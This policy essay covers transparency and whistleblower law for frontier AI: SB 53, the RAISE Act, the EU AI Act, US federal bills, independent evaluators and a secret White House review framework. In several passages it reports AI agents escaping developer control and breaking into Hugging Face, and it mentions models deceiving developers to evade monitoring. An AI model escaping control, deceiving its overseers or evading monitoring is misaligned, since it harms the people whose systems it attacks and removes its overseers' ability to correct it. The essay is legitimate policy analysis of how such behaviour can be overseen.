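California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety that took effect in January 2026, bans frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed which employees it covers. The final text protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This part of the law may therefore not protect an engineer who builds a secret model but has no safety duties.

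Under SB 53, a risk also counts as a danger only if it is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen that OpenAI's agent might escape and break into another company would have had good reason to report it, but the risk might not have met this threshold. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing American law would have protected an employee who reported it to the government.

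The proposed federal law, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would be broader. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, including Blackburn. It would cover current and former employees as well as contractors. They could report security weaknesses that might let a foreign power steal AI technology, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. According to the Whistleblowers Blog, a court could give dismissed workers their jobs back with double their lost pay, and companies could not make employees sign these rights away.

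The bill offers whistleblowers no reward, whereas the US financial regulator pays some people who report securities fraud. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the False Claims Act lets whistleblowers share in money that the government recovers from fraud. But hiding a powerful model from the public does not usually defraud the government. An employee with millions of dollars in company shares might want more than a promise of reinstatement under managers who resent them.

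The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has support but has not passed Congress. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups backing the bill, but a different committee has jurisdiction over it. In June 2026, he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The original bill was still pending in early November. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the defence bill was also in trouble because Congress had little time to settle disputes over military spending and Iran before Democrats took control of both chambers.

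Another federal proposal could replace some of the state rules. According to the office of one of its sponsors, it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original draft included its own whistleblower protections. Employees could end up better off, or they could lose state protections if Congress dropped those provisions during negotiations.

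The European Union relies on its general Whistleblower Directive, which since August 2026 also covers breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. But it covers only reports of breaches of EU law, leaves national security to the member states, and would probably do little for an engineer in San Francisco.

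Outsiders can't easily tell how much employees use these protections, because employees usually report in confidence. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymized summaries of reports from 2027, which may help. Even a well-written law can be hard to use. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may conclude that objecting is risky.

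For Hibbard's purposes, these laws also have a more basic gap. SB 53 protects employees who report to managers, the attorney general or federal authorities, and Grassley's bill has a similar list that includes Congress, but neither protects an employee who tells the public. Both also require the report to concern a danger, a security weakness or a violation of the law, and an employee may not be able to point to any of these in a secret AI project. A company could still fire someone who revealed only that it had a much stronger model than it admitted and was using it to design the next one.

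## What AI companies must disclose, and to whom

A standing duty to disclose could close this gap. Once the law requires companies to report certain models or uses, failing to report one is itself a violation, and nobody has to prove that the hidden project is dangerous. The public needs to care enough to get the law passed, but officials can keep enforcing it after public attention fades.

American factories have had such a duty since the 1980s. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a smaller leak at a plant in West Virginia followed in 1985. In 1986, Congress required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and made the figures public. Reported releases fell by almost half over the first decade, though some of the drop came from changes in how companies counted. But a factory's neighbours already know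 it exists, while a law against secret AI projects has to cover systems that nobody outside the company has heard of.

Public support doesn't always produce a law, either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 after eight members of Congress from the state told him that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical" (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). He signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. In Utah, a Republican's bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. A state House committee approved it without dissent in 2026, but it died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

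### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A frontier developer can easily reach the training threshold. By the measure Epoch AI uses for Hyperion, 100,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's B200 could perform about 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Even at 40 per cent of that speed, they would perform more than 10²⁶ operations in six days.

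These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model they release. The law sets no standard for what the documents should contain. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, developers only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage such risks.

SB 53 also covers internal deployment, but the disclosure is restricted. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, according to the text quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The public framework must explain how the developer handles risks from internal use, but not which models its staff use or for what.

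A company could therefore legally use an unreleased model to design its successor, send the state a summary of the risks and tell the public nothing. But SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives Californians some protection against lies like Volkswagen's.

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho reports that the state did not think the attack met the law's reporting threshold. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the Institute for Law & AI found that three clearly did not apply, since they require deaths, injuries or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The institute thought it was unclear whether the attack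 qualified.

A duty to report incidents also depends on the developer noticing them. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The same month, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the attack. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

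California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major AI lab had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

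The public learned about the 80 incidents from a lawsuit rather than from the disclosure law. Bonta's ordinary powers of investigation were more useful, but he knew to use them only because Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Those powers would have been little help against a project that had not yet attacked anyone.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Developers will also have to register with the state. Officials will learn from this which companies to watch, but not what those companies run internally. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Kwon and Casper.

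The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Most of these duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market. Kwon and Casper think internal use may trigger them too, since the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for itself. There is a narrow exemption for systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development.

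However, an explanatory passage in the Act excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a model that designs next year's product is essential to that product. If the company ran the model only in the United States, it could also argue that European law did not apply.

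A code of practice explains how companies can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Of the rules in these three laws, this one comes closest to Hibbard's demand to know what AI is for. But the public doesn't get the full report, and companies have to submit it only when they put the model on the market. Kwon and Casper note that for a model kept inside the company, the main document is a general description of the company's safety procedures.

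| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for the heaviest duties |
| Internal deployment | Included, with vague terms | Included, with vague terms | Partly included |
| What the public gets | Safety framework, reports on released models | Safety framework, reports on released models | Summary of training data, some summaries of safety documents |
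| What only officials get | Summaries of internal risks, incident reports | Summaries of internal risks, incident reports | Full model reports, incident reports |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
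| Enforcement by December 2026 | Attorney general sued OpenAI, but under other laws | Begins in January 2027 | European Commission has had the power to fine since August 2026 |

American fines are tiny for companies of this size. In the earlier deterrence calculation, a developer that gained $5 billion from secrecy and had a 50% chance of being exposed would choose openness only if it expected exposure to bring an extra penalty of more than $10 billion, even if the public was not hostile to AI. A company that skipped all four quarterly summaries in California would owe at most $4 million if each counted as one violation.

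The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $40 billion up to $1.2 billion. That is a large sum but far below $10 billion, and the Commission has been able to impose it for only four months. The laws may deter companies more by raising the risk of exposure than by threatening fines, because they require employees to prepare documents that investigators can later demand. A company caught hiding something from the state might also lose customers or face further lawsuits.

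### What a developer can still hide

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found that some of the most important words in the European and American rules had no definition. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both impose duties that depend on whether a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law specifies how much use is extensive, so the developer decides. A few dozen researchers working with thousands of AI agents might count as extensive use if officials measured computing power, but not if they counted staff.

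Another gap arises because internal models can change quickly. A company that sells a model has reason to keep each version stable because customers build on it, but its own staff can continually retrain the model they use internally and connect it to other systems. American developers report quarterly on internal risks, but neither state's law defines which changes require an update between reports. The EU's code requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, though the developer judges what is material.

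Three months is long enough that a developer that began training a model like OpenAI's mathematics model just after filing a summary could have published hundreds of results more than a month before the next summary was due.

Officials also have few ways to independently check what companies tell them. California and New York require companies to summarize risks but not to share the underlying test data, and neither state verifies the summaries. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Drug companies must give regulators detailed plans before they test a medicine on people. Officials who oversee internal AI often learn that a system exists only if the company tells them.

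A more intrusive law would not necessarily solve this. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But according to Kwon and Casper, its enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system. A company could avoid them by keeping its most dangerous model to itself, which a law against secret projects should discourage.

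### A list of what to disclose

Existing laws leave developers plenty of room to decide what a report on internal AI should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose fifteen items in four groups:

- **Capabilities.** How the internal models are related to the public ones, how they score on a few tests relevant to automating AI research, what share of the company's internal AI use they account for, and where they are much more capable than public models, such as in hacking.
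- **Usage.** What tasks the models do, whether they work without human direction for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures.** How the company monitors the models, how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how the models do on tests for misbehaviour.
- **Governance.** Which uses the company forbids, what rules its staff follow, how it would respond to worrying behaviour, how often it reviews all this, and roughly how many employees have access.

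Charnock and colleagues include models that customers can also buy, as long as staff use them for sensitive work such as AI research or maintaining the company's infrastructure. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could remove a model from its reports just by selling it.

The questions about usage matter most for transparency of purpose, and companies already answer some of them. Anthropic did so for Model 2, and OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. A standard list of questions would make it harder for a company to disclose only the harmless uses.

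Charnock and colleagues concede that some of this information would be risky to disclose or hard to produce. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's research strategy to competitors or alert them to a new model long before its release. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal use, others might feel they had to do the same. Some of the tests are expensive and hard to run reliably, and the best models may soon score too high for the results to be informative. Details of how a company uses its models could give away valuable methods, and details of its safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them.

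Most of their solutions involve telling the public less. Developers would publish brief summaries, delay some facts, and give the sensitive details to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. They would report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. These limits would protect trade secrets fairly well, and the public would still benefit from a summary that disclosed that a model was being used to help design its successor.

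Another concern for developers, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that the public or regulators might object to a model working with little human oversight. They admit that no arrangement can fully remove this reputational risk. Hibbard would not have wanted to remove it, because his argument depends on people objecting to what they learn. A developer could agree to everything else on the list but resist most strongly when asked to specify how much human oversight a model has.

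### Proposals in Washington

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined many other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders. The groups welcomed the companies' voluntary disclosures but complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. They asked for compulsory independent audits, and for outsiders to examine models both before companies use them internally and before they release them.

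Six weeks later, the group published its own framework, which would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. If Congress adopted it, a company would have to tell at least government officials if its strongest model was designing the next one. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, says the framework would give the federal government a closer look at this work while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with AI companies. But if the White House were helping to hide a secret project, as Kokotajlo expects, reporting it to the federal government would change very little.

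The federal bills are mostly about products. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act on 24 September (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The bill would require companies to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and how they prevent misuse. Companies would have to update this information when they released a new model or substantially changed an old one (WGMD, *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, would enforce the rules.

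The FTC would also enforce the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a House bill from Don Beyer, a Democrat, and two colleagues. The bill would require developers to describe their training data, the computing power they used, and a model's purposes and unintended consequences, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. Hibbard wanted companies to disclose those purposes. But the bill covers only models with more than 10 million monthly users, so it would exempt a model used only by a company's own employees. It went to a committee on 26 March, the latest step listed in LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026).

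The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, targets frontier developers more directly. It would require large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. As introduced, it would also have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would let states keep laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

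Whether federal law sets a minimum or a maximum matters because states have so far done more than Congress. California could still require public reports on internal models if federal law set a minimum. If it set a maximum, a company would have to persuade only the federal government to keep those reports confidential nationwide.

Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan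 laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the industry and prefers September's voluntary accord.

### How much companies tell the public

Without a legal duty to disclose, AI companies can become less open as well as more open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, including a model's training data, computing power, risks and effects on users.

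| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

Much of the improvement in 2024 came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the average company disclosed new information on about 17 questions. Companies had evidently been withholding some facts they were willing to reveal when asked. This is encouraging for Hibbard, because the researchers had no legal power and could pressure companies only with the prospect of an embarrassing score.

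The later 18-point drop is harder to interpret. The researchers changed many of the questions for 2025 and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so part of the drop may come from a harder test and a different group of companies. But companies were still particularly secretive about training data, computing power and how people used their models. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

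A company could score 100 and still have a secret project, because the index assesses each company's flagship model, which customers can normally use. The company could answer every question about that model without mentioning a stronger one its researchers use. The index is good evidence that voluntary openness is unreliable, but nobody can use it to tell which companies are hiding a model.

Few voters will read a 200-page safety report, so most will depend on journalists and specialists to find the important parts. If the company wrote the report, those specialists need access to the models to check it, and the right to tell the public what they find.

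### Who decides what evaluators can publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

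The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and banning anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These worries are reasonable, but the information a company most wants to protect may also be what outsiders need to judge a model's risks. If a new training method makes a model both much more capable and harder to monitor, the company will find it difficult to explain the danger without describing the method.

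Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts. But Reuters also saw a contract that could bar a firm from publishing confidential information without consent. The companies already use this kind of contract with some evaluators.

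Anthropic had apparently begun to soften its position by 8 October, and a week later it announced more generous terms for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data or the design of its models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what was cut, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

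Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic planned three levels, and evaluators at the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started at that level, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Readers would need to know which level an independent evaluator had before deciding how much to trust its findings.

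An evaluator can also feel pressure when the company has no veto. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The two groups changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but they stood by the findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

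METR and Redwood admitted that how they wrote, edited and redacted the report was also influenced by a worry that developers might not invite outside evaluators in after the next serious incident if the report was too harsh. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for evaluators to control their findings and be protected from retaliation, but a company that doesn't have to invite anyone can retaliate by choosing a different evaluator.

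California has begun to build an alternative. In September, Governor Newsom signed two laws, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. One creates a framework for independent AI audits, and the other sets up a state register of auditors with standards for their independence. A register doesn't by itself oblige a frontier developer to let an auditor in. If the law required an investigation after every serious incident and let the state choose the investigators, they could write a harsh report without risking their access to the next investigation.

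## Secrecy kept by governments

Hibbard expected governments to find and stop secret AI projects on the public's behalf. But a government may want to run such a project itself, or keep quiet about a company's. A milder version of this problem arose in the United States in 2026, when officials began reviewing unreleased AI models under rules they refused to publish.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model would be a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide which models were above the threshold.

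Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order did not authorise compulsory licences for new models. It made the tests classified, but not the framework.

Ten days later, acting without any framework, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had to turn both models off for everyone, as five Democratic senators described in an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). The two sides negotiated in private for 18 days before the department lifted the controls. Officials first cited an undisclosed security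 concern, which they later described as a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's customers knew the models were unavailable, but they couldn't judge whether the danger justified the shutdown.

### The decision not to publish

On 3 August, a White House official said the administration's AI framework was complete but would not say what was in it. The official added that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the text. They could not scan or photograph it, so they had to rely on memory, Axios reported.

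Some of the contents leaked the same day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources, reported that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. Developers would keep a model in a high-security environment during the review and log everyone who used it. The final text had no process for telling the public about incidents, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

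Critics came from both left and right. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that people want the government to test AI so that somebody independent can tell them whether a company's safety claims are sound. A secret review can't do this, and outsiders may suspect favouritism if officials approve a model or a grudge if they block one.

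On 9 September, 28 groups wrote to the president asking for the framework's release. They included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories warned that sharing the rules only with the largest AI companies could help those companies capture their regulator. In *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold (2026) noted that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

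### The lawsuit and the blank pages

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used FOIA to ask four agencies for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part and the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. The White House had announced GOLD EAGLE in July without naming any company that had joined.

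The agencies produced nothing in the first few weeks, and on 1 September the group sued. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argued that a normal FOIA timetable would be useless, because companies release new frontier models every few weeks or months and officials may apply the secret rules to each one. It added that outside researchers trying to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the government was testing for one. It also said the group did not want classified information. The group asked for a court order by the end of the month, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

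The government soon released 132 pages, which Protect Democracy shared with the AI researcher Gary Marcus. The quick response astonished him, but Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The pages showed, unsurprisingly, that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

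In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied for all four agencies that it had found 30 records and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with the refusal.

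| Records | Pages | Reasons for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

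The government offered the draft order as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. No item on the list was described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. A judge can read the documents privately and order officials to release some of them, but American courts usually defer to the government on national security. Congress might get the text sooner, because Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena it from January. Sean Cairncross, who implemented the June order as national cyber director, will not be in office to answer them. The White House replaced him in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

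### Which parts need to be secret

In their October letter, officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". They also said they had compiled the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Some of this information could be misused if published. Foreign hackers trying to steal an unreleased model might attack the partner with the weakest security, and a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to do badly on them to avoid review.

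The critics mostly accept this. The 28 groups conceded that the government might need to withhold some portions, and the senators said it could put sensitive answers in a classified annex. De Mooy (2026) points to export controls as a precedent in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. For decades, the United States has published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that bring a product under its rules while keeping its assessment methods classified, so companies can work out their obligations without learning what the government's experts know. De Mooy wants officials to publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review, and yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided.

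The comparison is imperfect because anyone can count the digits in an encryption key, but measuring a model's hacking ability takes a test, and a developer who can't see that test learns little from a threshold. De Mooy suggests using a public measure, such as computing power, as a first screen, though she admits that a developer can stay below such a limit or improve a model afterwards with little extra computing. This gives officials a reason to keep the tests secret and perhaps make the threshold less precise, but not to hide the legal basis for a review or the number of models they have reviewed.

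The government's claim to secrecy also changed. In August, an official defended withholding the framework even though it was unclassified. In October, the government withheld it under FOIA's national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. The two positions could be consistent, because long-standing rules sometimes allow officials to classify a document after someone requests it. A judge might still ask what had changed since August to justify classifying the framework.

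The framework gives officials early knowledge of unreleased models on condition that they protect the companies' confidential information. This is close to the situation Kokotajlo feared, in which the White House knows about a powerful model and the public does not. However, the framework is not itself a secret AI project, and a government that tests powerful models before their release may prevent a disaster.

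The public has lost another source of information. The Commerce Department centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its research, and the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

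### What governments publish about their own AI

The US government is more open about the AI it uses for ordinary work. In December 2020, Trump ordered civilian agencies to list their uses of AI every year and publish most of the list. Congress made the lists a legal requirement two years later. The combined inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, from sorting letters to predicting which patients might become seriously ill.

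In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 AI inventories it examined. But even a late entry can be useful. In June 2025, 404 Media used leaked emails to reveal that immigration officers were identifying people with a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify. The following January, the Department of Homeland Security published an inventory that added facts the leakers had not provided. It named the supplier and showed that officers had been using the app since May.

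The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish such a list, and other agencies can leave out uses too sensitive to share. Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, would therefore never have appeared in one. In 2024, the Biden administration told national security agencies to keep inventories of their riskiest uses of AI, but for senior officials rather than the public. The public learns almost nothing from the inventories about military AI, which particularly worried Hibbard.

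Other democracies have registers with similar gaps. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but a parliamentary committee complained that it had only 33 entries by the following January. The Dutch government's register has more than 1,000. Canada launched one in November 2025 with over 400 systems. The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but police and border agencies will register theirs in a section that only officials can read. The Act does not cover military or national security uses.

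According to the 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, only 18 per cent of countries require governments to disclose their use of AI.

Governments also buy much of their AI, so an official filling in a register may know only what the vendor has said. Some American cities and counties ask vendors to complete a standard fact sheet on how they trained a system and how well it works. The fact sheet is still the vendor's account of its own product, and few local governments have the staff to check it. When Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven American cities for a 2024 study, they found that cities often acquired AI without going through the normal purchasing process. A city might accept a free trial, for example, or get a new AI feature in software it already used, and may never have asked the vendor about the system.

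A register is therefore most useful for learning about AI that officials don't mind discussing. It could help citizens challenge an unfair benefits system, but would be unlikely to reveal a secret weapon.

### Biopreparat

In a democracy, journalists and courts can at least ask what the government is hiding. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can hide a huge project when nobody in the country can safely ask about it.

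The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and promised not to develop or stockpile such weapons. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products but secretly developed germ weapons (Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012). Some Soviet officials justified the work by assuming that the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The treaty had no inspections that might have shown them they were wrong.

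Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people at its height, according to Ken Alibek, its former deputy head. If all of them had known the secret for 15 years, even the lowest leak rate that Grimes calculated, 4 in a million per person per year, would have given an 83 per cent chance of at least one leak. But the first senior insider to tell the West was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad laboratory, who defected during a trip to France in October 1989. Many employees knew only their own part of the work. Those who knew more could not call a newspaper, and few could travel abroad.

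In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The secret police took away hospital records, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials publicly questioned that explanation in 1980, but some respected American scientists found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992, after 13 years of official secrecy, that the military had caused the outbreak. In 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

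Pasechnik's defection did not immediately inform the public either. The British and American governments raised his account privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, partly because they were negotiating with him over other weapons and did not want to weaken a reformer. British and American inspectors visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts misled and obstructed them. Yeltsin banned the work in 1992, and Alibek moved to the United States that year and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. But Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors. The US government still believes that Russia has an offensive programme, so exposure may have displaced the work rather than ended it.

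Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, is a counterexample to Hibbard's prediction that a secret project's size will reveal it. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. It is at least as hard to tell what a data centre is used for from its appearance. But the Soviet Union didn't need foreign suppliers or customers as most AI developers do, and a secret AI project today would need chips that only a few companies can make.

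### Public opinion and AI in China

China has the world's second-strongest AI industry and no competitive national elections. Its people can still influence policy, particularly when they complain about companies or local officials.

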